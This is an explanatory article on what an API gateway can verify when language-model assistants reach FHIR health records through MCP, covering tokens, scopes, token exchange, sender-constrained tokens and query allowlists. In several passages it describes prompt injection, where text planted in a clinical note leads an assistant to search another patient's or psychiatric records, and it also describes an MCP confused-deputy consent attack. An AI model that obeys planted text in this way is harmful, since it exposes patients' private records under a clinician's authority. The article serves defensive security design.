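# What an API gateway can and cannot check between a language model and a health record system

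## How a model's request reaches a health record

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that one program accepts from others. An API gateway is a program that sits between clients and a backend server and allows, changes, delays or refuses each request. Hospitals and health apps have begun to connect language models to patient records through APIs, and a gateway gives them one place to check each request before a clinical system acts on it.

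The records sit in an electronic health record (EHR) system. *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack* (Tiwari, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes an EHR as a computer-based patient history that care providers maintain over time, including diagnoses, medications, notes, laboratory results and vital signs. In the 1990s, hospitals bought systems that kept this data inside one institution. An early messaging standard, HL7 v2, spread widely, but hospitals customised it so heavily that meaning was often lost between systems. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) grew out of that experience and is now the standard format and web interface for exchanging health records.

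### Reads, searches and writes in FHIR

FHIR breaks a patient's record into resources. A resource is one record of a defined type: a Patient resource holds a name and birth date, an Observation holds a measurement, a MedicationRequest holds a prescription. Each has its own web address on the FHIR server, the backend system that stores resources and answers requests for them. HL7, the organisation that publishes the standard, defines the same interactions for every type, and each one pairs an HTTP method (the verb at the front of any web request) with an address. These four do most of the work, with [base] standing for the address of the server:

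| Interaction | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read | GET [base]/Patient/123 | Returns one resource |
| Search | GET [base]/Observation?patient=123 | Returns every resource that matches |
| Create | POST [base]/MedicationRequest | Adds a new resource |
| Update | PUT [base]/Patient/123 | Replaces an existing resource |

Search parameters follow the question mark in the address, and each is a named condition that selects which resources come back. A create or an update carries the new resource in the request body. A search usually has no body, but HL7 lets clients post search parameters in one, so a gateway that read only addresses would miss some searches.

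Health record systems identify laboratory tests by code. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, has the code 4548-4 in LOINC, a shared catalogue of tests and measurements. *MedAgentBench* (2025), an early trial of language models on a simulated EHR, gives models that code along with the task.

FHIR deliberately specifies little about security. HL7 notes that the API does not directly address authentication, authorization or the collection of audit records. A FHIR address therefore does not prove who is making the request, and other components have to supply that proof.

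### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A language model produces text and cannot open a network connection, so developers describe some functions to the model and have the surrounding program run whichever one it requests. The model makes this request by writing a tool call, a structured request that gives the function's name and arguments.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for AI applications to discover and call functions. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that the clinician uses, and it manages the conversation, the model and the user's consent. Each client runs inside the host and connects to exactly one server. The server offers these functions, called tools, and carries them out. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that a model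 can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the conversation. The same document recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

The tools in *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) are a realistic example of what a clinical assistant might have. Nine of the 14 tools search a FHIR server, four create resources on it and one writes files. Models call them through a plain function-calling interface instead of MCP, but the calls have the same shape. The laboratory search takes a patient, a category, a code and a date as its main arguments. Tasks adapted from real consultations between physicians needed 27 tool calls on average, so a single instruction from a doctor can reach the record system as dozens of separate requests.

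A tool with four fixed arguments restricts a model's requests before they leave the MCP server. If the developers had instead written a tool that accepts any FHIR address as free text, the components behind it, including the gateway, would have to do all the restricting.

### One request from question to answer

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a clinician asks an assistant for a patient's HbA1c results over the past two years. The patient's identifier on the FHIR server is 123.

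Google's *Secure FHIR Data Access Design Doc*, the plan for an open-source gateway aimed at health workers in poorly connected places, follows the usual order and starts with sign-in. The app sends the user to an authorization server, where the user proves who they are. The app gets back a short-lived code and exchanges it for an access token, a credential sent with each request. The token lists its holder's permissions, called scopes, such as the right to read one patient's Observations. SMART on FHIR is the standard way for applications to obtain these tokens and scopes for FHIR servers.

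A request that goes through an MCP server should involve two tokens. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an MCP server may accept only tokens that are valid for its own use and must not pass on any others, so a client may not give it a FHIR token to forward. The clinician's token therefore stops at the MCP server, which needs a second token for the FHIR side. These rules apply only where the developers have switched authorization on, because MCP makes it optional. A server on the user's own machine normally takes its credentials from local settings. A hospital cannot tell from the use of MCP alone on whose authority a request is made.

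The model now writes a tool name and arguments, and the client wraps them in a message. Leaving out the version and client details that every MCP request must also carry, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_labs",
    "arguments": {
      "patient": "123",
      "code": "4548-4",
      "date": "ge2024-12-05"
    }
  }
}
```

In a date, the letters "ge" mean "on or after". The models that Liu and colleagues tested used "ge" in this way, for example to fetch a patient's heart rate since a given day.

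The MCP server checks the first token, translates the arguments into a FHIR search and attaches the second token:

```
GET [base]/Observation?patient=123&code=4548-4&date=ge2024-12-05
Authorization: Bearer [second token]
```

When the search reaches the gateway, the gateway verifies the token, checks the method, resource type and parameters against its rules, and confirms that the token covers patient 123. If these checks pass, it forwards the search to the FHIR server with either the same token or its own credential. The server returns the matching Observations as one bundle, which contains about eight results for a patient tested every three months. The bundle goes back through the gateway and the MCP server to the host, and the model turns it into a sentence or a chart.

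| Component | Token | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Host and its client | Holds the first token | The whole conversation, the tool call and the result |
| Language model | None | Whatever text the host supplies |
| MCP server | Receives the first, holds the second | The tool name, the arguments and the FHIR response |
| Gateway | Receives the second | The FHIR request, the claims in the token and the response |
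| FHIR server | Receives the second, or the gateway's own | The forwarded request and all stored resources |
| Authorization server | Issues both (or two such servers issue one each) | The sign-in, the client program and the requested scopes |

The client attaches the token after the model has written the call, so the model never needs or holds it. Text that misleads the model therefore cannot extract the token from it, but can still lead it to write a call that the client then sends with the clinician's full authority.

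### The gateway and the components around it

Several components handle security, although people often refer to them together as "the security layer." A hospital that treats them as one thing will expect the gateway to do work that other components should do.

The authorization server decides what a user may access and records the decision in the token, but it takes no part in the HbA1c search itself. For this reason, Google uses one service to establish identity and access rules and has the gateway enforce them on every query. If the authorization server grants a clinician too much access, the gateway will allow that access unless it has rules of its own.

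The FHIR server may also apply its own rules. Google assumed that it would not, because the gateway had to work in front of any FHIR server, but many hospitals cannot assume this. The same document cites a warning in the SMART specification that a server may reject a request that the scopes allow, or leave out some results. If a clinician expects eight HbA1c results and only five come back, the gateway's log will not show whether the patient missed three tests or the server withheld three results.

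Limits enforced at either of these points hold whether the model is reasoning well, confused or under an attacker's influence. SMART Health IT's *Comments on FDA Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that an application with read-only scopes cannot place an order through that connection, "however it reasons".

A prompt or answer filter sits beside the model and examines language, either the clinician's question or the model's reply. It might stop a question about a celebrity's test results or flag a reply that contains a dangerous dose. But it has to interpret wording, and a harmless-sounding question can still produce an overbroad search. The gateway has no access to the wording, but it can distinguish a GET from a POST with certainty.

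Some published designs have no separate gateway. *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and EHR Insights through LLMs* (2025) describes an open-source system with four components: an agent, a FHIR server that the agent reaches through MCP, a language model and a web interface where users pick the role of clinician, caregiver or patient. In the workflow that *MedAgentBench* envisions, the agent sends requests directly to the FHIR server. In such designs, the tools or the FHIR server must do any checking. Verifying that a user is a clinician also requires a token that proves it, because selecting that role from a menu does not.

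### What reaches the gateway

For each request, the gateway receives the identity claims in the token, such as the user's name, the client program and the scopes. It also receives the HTTP method, the address, the search parameters and, for a write, the body, and it can record the time of arrival. The gateway handles the response too, and Google's design allows it to inspect the returned resources and remove some before passing on the rest.

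A hospital could put a gateway one hop earlier, between the MCP client and the MCP server. A sample request in Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's blog post on its July revision, carries the method and the tool's name in HTTP headers, where an intermediary can read them without opening the body. Developers may copy chosen arguments into headers too, but Model Context Protocol advises against this for personal data, which includes patient identifiers. The gateway would have to parse the body to learn which patient a call concerns, and it would need to be able to interpret every tool's calls. The job is simpler in front of the FHIR server, because all requests there follow one standard form, whichever tool produced them.

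A gateway in either position never receives the conversation, because Model Context Protocol is designed to keep the full history with the host and specifies that servers should not be able to read it. Suppose three clinicians each trigger the HbA1c search above. The first is adjusting the patient's insulin, and the second is curious about a neighbour. The third asked for something else, but the assistant followed an instruction planted in a clinical note, an attack known as prompt injection. If all three hold tokens that cover patient 123, the gateway receives the same method, address and parameters each time, with no record of what the user wanted.

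The gateway also cannot check how a model uses the data it retrieves. Liu and colleagues print the log of one failed run, in which a model had to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol. The model sensibly searched the right patient's record for cortisol, sodium, potassium and recent notes, and a gateway would have had no grounds to refuse those searches. One of the notes stated that she had the secondary form of the condition, but the model diagnosed the primary form and recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that she did not need and that can raise blood pressure and cause fluid overload. Its written plan also included an urgent cardiology referral, but the model never created the order, so a gateway would have had no request to check.

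Even the data the gateway passes on may differ from what the model receives. In the same experiments, the software around the model truncated any tool response longer than 10,000 characters and added a hint to narrow the search. A gateway log would show that a long list of results went out, even though the model might have received only the beginning.

A gateway also has difficulty connecting requests over time. FHIR requests arrive one by one, and MCP has had no protocol-level session since July 2026, so nothing in a single message links it to the one before. Google kept the core of its gateway stateless too, so that it would scale easily. To detect a pattern across 27 calls, or 27,000, a gateway must keep its own records or consult a system that does.

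### Epic's plans for 2027

Until recently, a hospital that wanted to connect an outside AI agent to its records had to build much of this chain itself. Epic, a leading American EHR vendor, plans to supply more of it. Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, reports that Antonia Papajani, who leads the company's third-party relations, discussed MCP at a conference session on 18 November. Epic had already outlined outgoing connections for 2027, and she said that the company would build incoming ones alongside them. She did not say in which month the incoming connections would arrive, or which clinical and administrative functions outside agents could use through them.

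Outgoing and incoming connections raise different problems. Outgoing connections, which Epic launched in October under the name Connectors, let Epic's own agents fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). The risk there is mostly in what patient data leaves with the call. With incoming connections, an agent that neither Epic nor the hospital built sends requests towards the record, as in the HbA1c search.

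MCP will not by itself widen what such agents can do. Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health said at the same session that "MCP is just an API" and argued that it would inherit the limits of whatever functions an EHR makes accessible. That seems right, and a tool call that ends in a FHIR search needs the same scrutiny as any other FHIR search. The amount of traffic and the number of parties behind it may well change, however. Epic already counts more than 3,700 connected apps, and SMART Health IT notes that patients are linking their records to general-purpose assistants through an interface that US rules require certified EHRs to offer. Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, told the session that patients and health systems choose which applications connect, and that "we can't be the gatekeepers of every application".

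Much of the gatekeeping therefore falls to hospitals, which need to know which properties of a request a gateway can determine from the request itself, the token and the gateway's own records. A gateway can determine from the address of the HbA1c search that it concerns patient 123. The token identifies the clinician whose authority it carries, and the gateway's log may show forty similar searches in the past minute. None of these shows whether the clinician needed two years of results or only the latest one.

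## Tying each request to a user, a patient and a program

Authentication binding means tying a request to a verified user, patient, client program and destination, so that its credential does not work elsewhere. A gateway can check these four ties in the HbA1c search without evaluating the query itself, because the evidence comes from the access token and the authorization server that issued it.

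In that search, the clinician's application presents the MCP token to the MCP server, and the MCP server presents the FHIR token to the gateway. The gateway should never receive the MCP token.

### Reading an access token

Many authorization servers write access tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). A JWT has a short header, a set of claims and a digital signature that covers both. Bertocci, in *RFC 9068*, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards, sets out a common format, so that one vendor's gateway can read tokens from another vendor's authorization server. The claims in the FHIR token might look like this:

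```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.hospital.example",
  "aud": "https://fhir.hospital.example",
  "sub": "dr-osei",
  "client_id": "chart-mcp-server",
  "scope": "patient/Observation.rs",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100,
  "jti": "a81f-0097"
}
```

The two long numbers are times, in seconds since the start of 1970. The authorization server issued this token at 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026, and it expires five minutes later.

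The gateway first checks the token's signature. As Duende Software's *Why a Standard JWT Access Token Matters* (2026) explains, the token's header identifies the signing algorithm and the key, and the gateway looks up the matching public key in a list that the issuer publishes. The header also gives the token's type. A gateway that doesn't check the type could mistakenly accept an ID token, another kind of JWT, which is produced at sign-in and proves who logged in but grants no access.

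If the signature verifies, the holder of the private key wrote these claims and nobody has changed them since. Anyone can set up a server and sign tokens with it, so the gateway checks that the issuer (`iss`) is on a list of authorization servers that the hospital trusts. It also checks that the token has not expired (`exp`). It then checks the audience (`aud`), which is the address where the token is meant to work. A token for the hospital's appointment system fails this check, even if the same authorization server signed it and it has not expired.

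The subject (`sub`) is the clinician. The client (`client_id`) is the program that requested the token, which in this hop is the MCP server. A gateway cannot tell from `client_id` which assistant or model the clinician was using.

### Scopes and the missing patient

The scope in the example follows the grammar in HL7's *SMART App Launch*. The letters after the dot come from the sequence "cruds", for create, read, update, delete and search, so `patient/Observation.rs` allows a client to read and search Observations. A gateway has to parse scopes exactly. An older version of the grammar used whole words, such as `.read`, and HL7 warns that a program could misread that as `.rd` and grant permission to delete.

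A scope can also include a search condition, such as one that limits Observations to laboratory results. Without such a condition, scopes often allow more than the app needs. In one of HL7's examples, an app that needs to add blood pressure readings receives `patient/Observation.c`, which also lets it add any other kind of Observation.

The scope does not identify the patient. In HL7's words, these scopes are "all about what and not who". When a clinician opens an app from the chart of patient 123, the authorization server puts the patient's identifier next to the token in its response to the client:

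```json
{
  "access_token": "[the token]",
  "patient": "123"
}
```

The gateway never receives this response. It can identify the patient by introspection, which means asking the authorization server for a description of the token. *SmartOnFhir v2* lists scopes, users and patients among the details that introspection reveals. Alternatively, the hospital can have its authorization server copy the patient's identifier into the token as an extra claim. Without either arrangement, the gateway can confirm that the token covers one patient's Observations but cannot tell which patient.

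| Tie | Where the gateway finds it | Example of a request that fails |
|---|---|---|
| User | `sub`, under a trusted issuer's signature | The signature comes from an unknown server |
| Patient | Introspection, or an added claim | The search is for patient 456 and the token is for patient 123 |
| Client program | `client_id` | The hospital has suspended the program |
| Destination | `aud` | The token is for the appointment system |

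The gateway can make all four ties only for scopes that begin with `patient/`. A scope that begins with `user/` covers every record the user may see, so it ties a request to a clinician but not to a patient. The hospital's own permission system limits what that clinician may see, and HL7 notes that neither SMART nor FHIR provides a way to model those limits, so the gateway needs its own copy of the rules or has to leave the decision to the FHIR server. A scope that begins with `system/` belongs to a program running without a user, and the hospital configures that program's limits.

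Even a token tied to a patient can be out of date, because it keeps the patient who was in context at launch. If the clinician moves to another chart and the assistant does not get a new token, a question about "this patient" can return the first patient's results even though every check passes.

### The assistant as a confused deputy

A service account is an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. Fire Arrow's *Agentic LLM Access to FHIR Data*, a guide from a vendor of FHIR servers, lists jobs that need one: scheduled batch work, research across many patients, and background monitoring for critical laboratory results. No user is signed in during a nightly batch job, so there is no user token. An assistant that answers a signed-in person can use that person's token instead, although a service account with broad rights is easier to set up.

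Suppose a hospital puts an assistant in its patient portal and gives it a service account with the scope `system/*.rs`, which allows it to read and search everything. Patient 123 signs in. She is entitled to one record, her own, but she asks for the HbA1c results of patient 456, who is her neighbour. The model writes the tool call, and the MCP server sends this:

```
GET [base]/Observation?patient=456&code=4548-4
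Authorization: Bearer [service account token]
```

| Check | With the service account's token | With patient 123's own token |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, issuer, expiry, audience | Pass | Pass |
| Client program | Pass | Pass |
| Scope | Pass (`system/*.rs`) | Pass (`patient/Observation.rs`) |
| Patient | Nothing to compare | Refuse, because the token is for 123 |
| Name in the log | The assistant's account | Patient 123 |

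When the assistant uses the service account, the gateway forwards the search and the neighbour's results come back. The assistant is a confused deputy, a program led to use its own authority for a party that lacks it. Nobody stole a credential or broke into a server. The same thing would happen if patient 123 asked an innocent question and text planted in a letter on her record led the model to search for patient 456.

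The hospital could try to prevent this in the assistant's own code. After the model plans its searches, Fire Arrow's sample program, for example, overwrites the patient parameter in each one with the identifier that came with the user's question. This stops the model from searching patient 456's records. But the identifier arrives in the body of the user's request, where a user who knows how can change it. The sample program is still safe because it also sends the user's own token, so the FHIR server refuses the search. If the program used a service account instead, the edited request would succeed.

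For jobs that need a service account, Fire Arrow recommends a dedicated role, a short list of resource types and no write access. These limits reduce what a misled program can reach, but the gateway still cannot determine on whose behalf each request is made.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), "confused deputy" refers to a narrower attack that gives the attacker a valid token in a real user's name. It affects an MCP server that has a single client identity at another company's authorization server and lets new MCP clients register themselves. When a user first signs in, the authorization server stores a cookie in the browser to remember the consent. An attacker then registers a new client and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the browser presents the cookie, so the authorization server skips the consent screen. The authorization code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it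 for a token. A downstream gateway would find nothing wrong with the attacker's requests. The MCP server can prevent this by asking the user to consent to each client separately before it starts the sign-in.

### Token passthrough and token exchange

For the assistant to act with the user's rights, the MCP server needs a FHIR token issued in the user's name. MCP forbids the easiest way to get one, which is to forward the client's token, a practice known as token passthrough.

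The problem with token passthrough, in which the MCP server forwards the token it received, is that the token's audience is the MCP server, so a gateway that checks audiences will refuse it. Passthrough works only if someone drops an audience check, so that either the gateway accepts tokens meant for the MCP server or the MCP server accepts tokens meant for the FHIR server.

If the MCP server forwards the token it receives from the clinician's application, that application holds a token that works directly at the gateway. It can then bypass the MCP server, including its rate limits and fixed-argument tools. Model Context Protocol adds that the backend's logs may attribute requests to the wrong source, and that someone with a stolen token can extract data through an MCP server that doesn't validate tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* require the FHIR token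 to come from the backend's own authorization server.

Token exchange is a standard way to get that token. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, describe a server that receives a token from its caller and trades it for one that suits a backend. For the HbA1c search, the MCP server would send the authorization server a message like this one (without the encoding that web forms need):

```
POST /token
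Host: auth.hospital.example
Authorization: Basic [the MCP server's own credentials]

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&resource=https://fhir.hospital.example
&scope=patient/Observation.rs
&subject_token=[the MCP token]
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
```

The authorization server verifies the MCP server's credentials and the MCP token, checks whether this server may call the FHIR server for this clinician, and returns a new token with the FHIR address as its audience. The new token can have a narrower scope and a much shorter life, such as the one minute in the RFC's example. If the authorization server did not check the MCP server's credentials, anyone who stole an MCP token could exchange it for a FHIR token.

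The new token can represent the MCP server's role in two ways. Under impersonation, the token identifies only the clinician, and the gateway cannot distinguish the MCP server from the clinician. Under delegation, the token identifies both. The MCP server includes a further token that identifies itself, and the authorization server can then add an actor claim to the result:

```json
{
  "sub": "dr-osei",
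  "act": { "sub": "chart-mcp-server" }
}
```

Delegation suits a hospital better because an investigator can separate what the clinician did from what software did in the clinician's name. If a request passes through several programs, each exchange can nest the previous actor inside the new one. But Jones and colleagues allow a gateway to base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as informational. A hospital therefore cannot rely on an assistant's name deeper in the chain to block that assistant's requests.

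The standards for representing AI agents in tokens are still unsettled. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposal from April 2026, McGuinness finds no consistent profile for software that acts on behalf of people and wants every token to identify the registered client, the authorizing person and the acting program separately. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026), Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues note that token exchange has no common rules for validating a chain of actors. Both are drafts, so for now a gateway has to follow whatever convention its authorization server uses.

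RFC 8693, the general standard for token exchange, has no field for a patient in context, so the hospital must make sure that its authorization server carries patient 123 over to the new token. Revocation does not carry over automatically either. If the hospital revokes the clinician's MCP token, a FHIR token obtained from it may keep working until it expires, which is a good reason to give the FHIR token a short lifetime.

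### When a vendor recommends forwarding

Fire Arrow recommends a design that looks very much like passthrough, in which an agent service takes the clinician's token from the incoming request and attaches it to every FHIR call. The vendor calls this the most secure approach because the FHIR server then applies the clinician's limits and logs each access under the clinician's name.

MCP's rule does not apply to the agent service in the guide, because that service is an ordinary web service. The rule also does not apply when the clinician's application calls the FHIR server itself with a token it obtained for that purpose. An MCP server on the clinician's own machine may read a FHIR token from its local settings, and the rule does not apply then either, because no MCP client has given the server a token to pass on.

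The two pieces of advice conflict when a developer replaces Fire Arrow's agent service with a remote MCP server that has authorization switched on. No single token can satisfy both, because the server must not forward a token issued for the MCP server and must reject one issued for the FHIR server.

A token exchange can serve both aims, though. It can produce a FHIR token for the same clinician and patient with no wider rights, which is what Fire Arrow wants from forwarding, and it can also identify the clinician and the software separately. In Fire Arrow's design, the FHIR server cannot distinguish a direct call from an agent's call. The vendor presents this as a convenience because existing access rules apply unchanged, but it makes an odd request harder to investigate.

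Following MCP's rule against token passthrough is not sufficient either. An MCP server can accept only tokens issued for it, forward none of them, and call the FHIR server with a service account that can read every record. This complies with the rule because the FHIR token is separate and properly issued, but it has the same confused deputy problem as the patient portal. Forwarding the user's token would be safer. A hospital that asks a vendor about passthrough should also ask whose name is in the FHIR token.

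### Tokens that only one program can use

Everything so far assumes that the program presenting a token is the one that obtained it. The gateway cannot verify this for an ordinary bearer token, because anyone who holds the token can use it. If the FHIR token leaks from a log file, the `client_id` inside it still identifies the MCP server, no matter who sends the token.

A sender-constrained token works only with a private key that the client keeps. One way to constrain a token is mutual TLS. In a normal encrypted web connection, only the server presents a certificate. Under mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. In *RFC 8705*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, the authorization server puts a hash of the client's certificate into the token. The gateway compares that hash with a hash of the certificate on the connection and must reject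 the request if they differ.

The gateway must require the client's certificate while the connection is being set up, before it has received any token. The gateway is also the right place for the check because it usually ends the client's connection and opens its own to the FHIR server, which then cannot examine the client's certificate directly.

The other method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), works at the level of single requests. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, have the client sign a small proof for each request with its private key. For the HbA1c search, the proof would contain:

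```json
{
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://fhir.hospital.example/Observation",
  "iat": 1796464830,
  "jti": "7c2e-4410",
  "ath": "[hash of the FHIR token]"
}
```

The gateway verifies the proof's signature and checks that the key is the one the authorization server tied the token to. It also compares the proof's method, address, time and token hash with the request. It can keep a list of recent `jti` values to catch a reused proof.

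The standard leaves everything after the URL's question mark out of the proof, which in this search means the patient, the test code and the dates. The proof above would therefore also match a search for patient 456. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to protect the message's integrity, and they allow extensions that cover more of the request. Basic DPoP ties a search to a program but not to a patient, so the gateway still has to compare `patient=123` with the token's patient context.

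Fett and colleagues also put less emphasis on audience checks than the MCP specification does. They consider these checks "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments" and prefer sender-constrained tokens as the defence against a server that reuses the tokens it receives. A hospital with one FHIR address and a handful of MCP servers can reasonably use both. It has to switch on the DPoP check at the gateway, because a server that does not recognise DPoP will probably accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token.

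Neither method helps if something manipulates the legitimate client. Fett and colleagues concede that a malicious script running inside a web browser client can use the client's key, and they put that threat out of scope. Planted text in a clinical note has a similar effect, because the MCP server signs a valid proof for whatever call the model writes.

### SMART Permission Tickets

The HbA1c search took place inside one hospital, where one authorization server could identify the clinician, the patient and the program. A patient with records at five hospitals would normally have to sign in at each. SMART Permission Tickets are a proposal for letting the patient sign in only once. *Permission Ticket Architecture* is a draft dated 5 August 2026 from the Argonaut Project, an industry group that develops FHIR specifications.

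A permission ticket is a JWT that a trusted issuer signs after it has verified the facts behind a request, such as the patient's identity and consent. The patient's app presents the ticket to each hospital through token exchange, and each hospital that accepts it issues a local access token without making the patient log in again. The draft defines four ticket types, which cover access by patients, access by their delegates and two uses by insurers, but not access by a clinician working inside a hospital.

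The ticket describes the patient by name, birth date and identifiers, since the issuer may not have the hospital's own number for the patient. The hospital must compare this description with its records and refuse the ticket unless exactly one matches. The ticket's audience can be a whole network of hospitals, so it restricts the destination less than the FHIR token above does.

Presenter binding ties a ticket to a program. The issuer can write a fingerprint of the app's public key into the ticket. When the app authenticates to the hospital, it signs a message with its private key, and the hospital computes the fingerprint of the matching public key and compares it with the one in the ticket. Instead of a fingerprint, the ticket can contain the app's identity in a trust framework, a group of organisations that follow common rules. Tickets for patients and their delegates must have a presenter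 binding. Tickets between organisations may omit it, in which case any client that the hospital can authenticate within the ticket's audience may redeem them.

The draft puts every limit in a part of the ticket called `access`, and a hospital must reject the whole ticket if it cannot enforce one of them, including a limit its software does not recognise. If an issuer invented a limit called `max_results` and set it to 50, software that skipped the unknown field would release more than the issuer authorised. Fields elsewhere in the ticket hold facts, such as the name of a care programme, and the hospital may ignore any it does not recognise, on the reasoning that a missing fact can only make its decision more cautious. A gateway could usefully apply the same rule to any token.

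Once the ticket passes, the hospital grants the intersection of five sets: what the app requests, what the ticket allows, what the app is eligible for, what the ticket type allows, and what the hospital's own policies and systems permit. The draft's *Constraint* page on scopes describes those in the ticket as a ceiling. Suppose patient 123 uses a health assistant with these inputs:

- The assistant requests Observations, Conditions and MedicationRequests.
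- The ticket allows laboratory Observations, Conditions, MedicationRequests and AllergyIntolerances, for the period from 5 December 2024 to 5 December 2026.
- The assistant's registration covers Observations, MedicationRequests and AllergyIntolerances.
- The ticket type, patient self-access, adds no limit on record types.
- The hospital releases medication lists only after a pharmacist has reviewed them, so it excludes MedicationRequests from automatic release.

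| Records to read and search | Request | Ticket | Registration | Ticket type | Hospital | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory Observations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Other Observations | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MedicationRequests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AllergyIntolerances | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

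Only laboratory Observations remain. The assistant can run the HbA1c search, but the hospital must treat it as though it also contained `date=ge2024-12-05` and `date=le2026-12-05`, which excludes a result from November 2024. The authorization server may be unable to enforce this date limit when it issues the token, so it must pass the limit, in the token or through introspection, to a component that can filter results. A gateway could do this. If the component responsible for filtering results cannot filter them, it must refuse the request.

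The date limit is less strict for other kinds of record. *SMART Permission Tickets* filters Conditions by the date they were recorded, so a disease that began twenty years ago passes the filter if a doctor entered it last month. A hospital may also release an old allergy that is still active. The draft requires consent screens to show patients that the period is approximate.

Redeeming the ticket produces an access token that is an ordinary bearer token. Presenter binding prevents a thief from redeeming a stolen ticket without the app's key, but it does not protect the access token, so anyone who steals that token can use it until it expires. The Argonaut Project allows hospitals to add DPoP or mutual TLS but does not define how. A hospital that adopts tickets for their security should probably add one of them.

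The draft also does not distinguish between an app that a person operates and an autonomous agent. The trust framework or the data holder, here the hospital, decides whether an AI agent may register and redeem tickets. The hospital has to make that decision when it registers the client, because no field in the ticket marks a request as coming from an agent.

### Authority and intention

An earlier version of the draft's *Use Case Catalog* notes that a permission ticket for patient self-access does not prove that the patient ever received care at the hospital, or that local policy and law allow the release of every category of data. The hospital can settle both questions of authority from its own records, but it is harder to establish whether the user intended the request.

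Suppose the clinician has patient 123's chart open and the hospital has set up access correctly. The FHIR token identifies the clinician and the MCP server, covers only patient 123, and can be used only at the FHIR address and with the MCP server's key. Its scope is `patient/*.rs`. The clinician asks for HbA1c results, but planted text in a note leads the model to search for the patient's psychiatric notes as well. The MCP server signs a proof and sends the search. The gateway can establish that this clinician is authorized to make this request through this program, but it has no evidence that the clinician wanted the psychiatric notes.

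The clinician approved a whole class of requests at sign-in, and the model later chose the individual requests. An actor claim would show that software was acting for the clinician, but it would be identical in the search for HbA1c and the search for psychiatric notes. To prove that the clinician intended a particular query, the gateway would need something like the clinician's signed approval of that exact query, which neither a SMART scope nor a DPoP proof contains. For patients and insurers, a ticket can include the reason for a request, but the gateway cannot tell from the ticket whether the reason the issuer gave is true.

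Binding limits what a misled assistant can reach. With this token, an assistant following the planted text can reach anything in patient 123's record, but a search for patient 456 fails. If the hospital had limited the scope to laboratory Observations, the gateway would also have refused the search for psychiatric notes.

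## Checking the form and reach of a query

Tying a token to patient 123 restricts requests to her records, but it doesn't determine which of them a request may fetch or how many at once. Query validation controls both by checking a request's method, target and parameters against rules before the gateway forwards it. This requires the gateway to understand FHIR as well as tokens.

### Allowlists and blocklists

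A gateway with an allowlist permits only what is on the list, while one with a blocklist permits everything except what is on the list.

The difference matters when a request arrives that nobody anticipated. Suppose a hospital wants to keep a billing assistant away from laboratory results, so it blocks `GET [base]/Observation?patient=123`. FHIR has several other ways to fetch the same results:

```
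GET  [base]/Observation?subject=Patient/123
GET  [base]/Patient/123/Observation
POST [base]/Observation/_search      (with patient=123 in the body)
GET  [base]/Patient/123/$everything
```

The blocklist needs an entry for each of these, and for any new form the server's next upgrade adds. An allowlist for the billing assistant would contain searches for insurance claims and coverage, so none of the four requests would match it. Fire Arrow's *Authorization Concepts* applies the same logic to whole interfaces. In that vendor's FHIR server, permission to read a resource through the ordinary web interface does not extend to GraphQL, a second query language, so an administrator has to write a rule for each.

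An allowlist blocks legitimate requests until someone adds them to the list. This is a minor problem for an assistant with fixed tools, because the tools determine the form of every query. The nine search tools in PhysicianBench would need roughly nine entries. If a tool accepts any FHIR address as free text, the hospital has to keep extending the list or accept that the gateway will block many of the model's requests.

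### Four methods in one gateway

Google's open-source gateway, now called the FHIR Info Gateway, has two main parts. The core decodes the token and parses the query, and a plugin called an access checker decides whether to grant the request. Google proposes four methods that plugin developers can combine.

One check is to confine each query to a single patient. This relies on the patient compartment, the set of resources that FHIR defines as belonging to one patient. HL7 publishes a table of the resource types in the compartment and the search parameters that link each type to a patient. A library in the gateway's core uses the compartment definition to extract the patients a query refers to. For the HbA1c search, it finds patient 123. A sample plugin then compares that ID with a `patient_id` claim in the token.

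Some useful data, such as a list of clinics, belongs to no patient. Developers can write templates, or request patterns, to allow these queries. In the Info Gateway, a request that matches a template skips the patient check; Google's *Concepts* describes the file of allowed queries as a list of requests that bypass the access checker. If a developer adds a template for Observation searches with any test code, perhaps to feed a dashboard, every signed-in user can search every patient's Observations. Developers can also block requests that match a template, and the first release disabled reverse chaining, which selects patients by conditions on their other records.

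In rewriting, the gateway changes a query before forwarding it. In one of Google's examples, a health worker searches for all of a patient's Observations and the gateway adds `code:not=http://loinc.org|59419-2`, which excludes HIV viral load. In post-processing, the last method, the gateway inspects the returned resources and removes any that the user isn't allowed to see.

Google released the gateway in June 2022 without all of this, and Google's *Releases* lists what its developers added afterwards:

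| Method | First release | Later additions |
|---|---|---|
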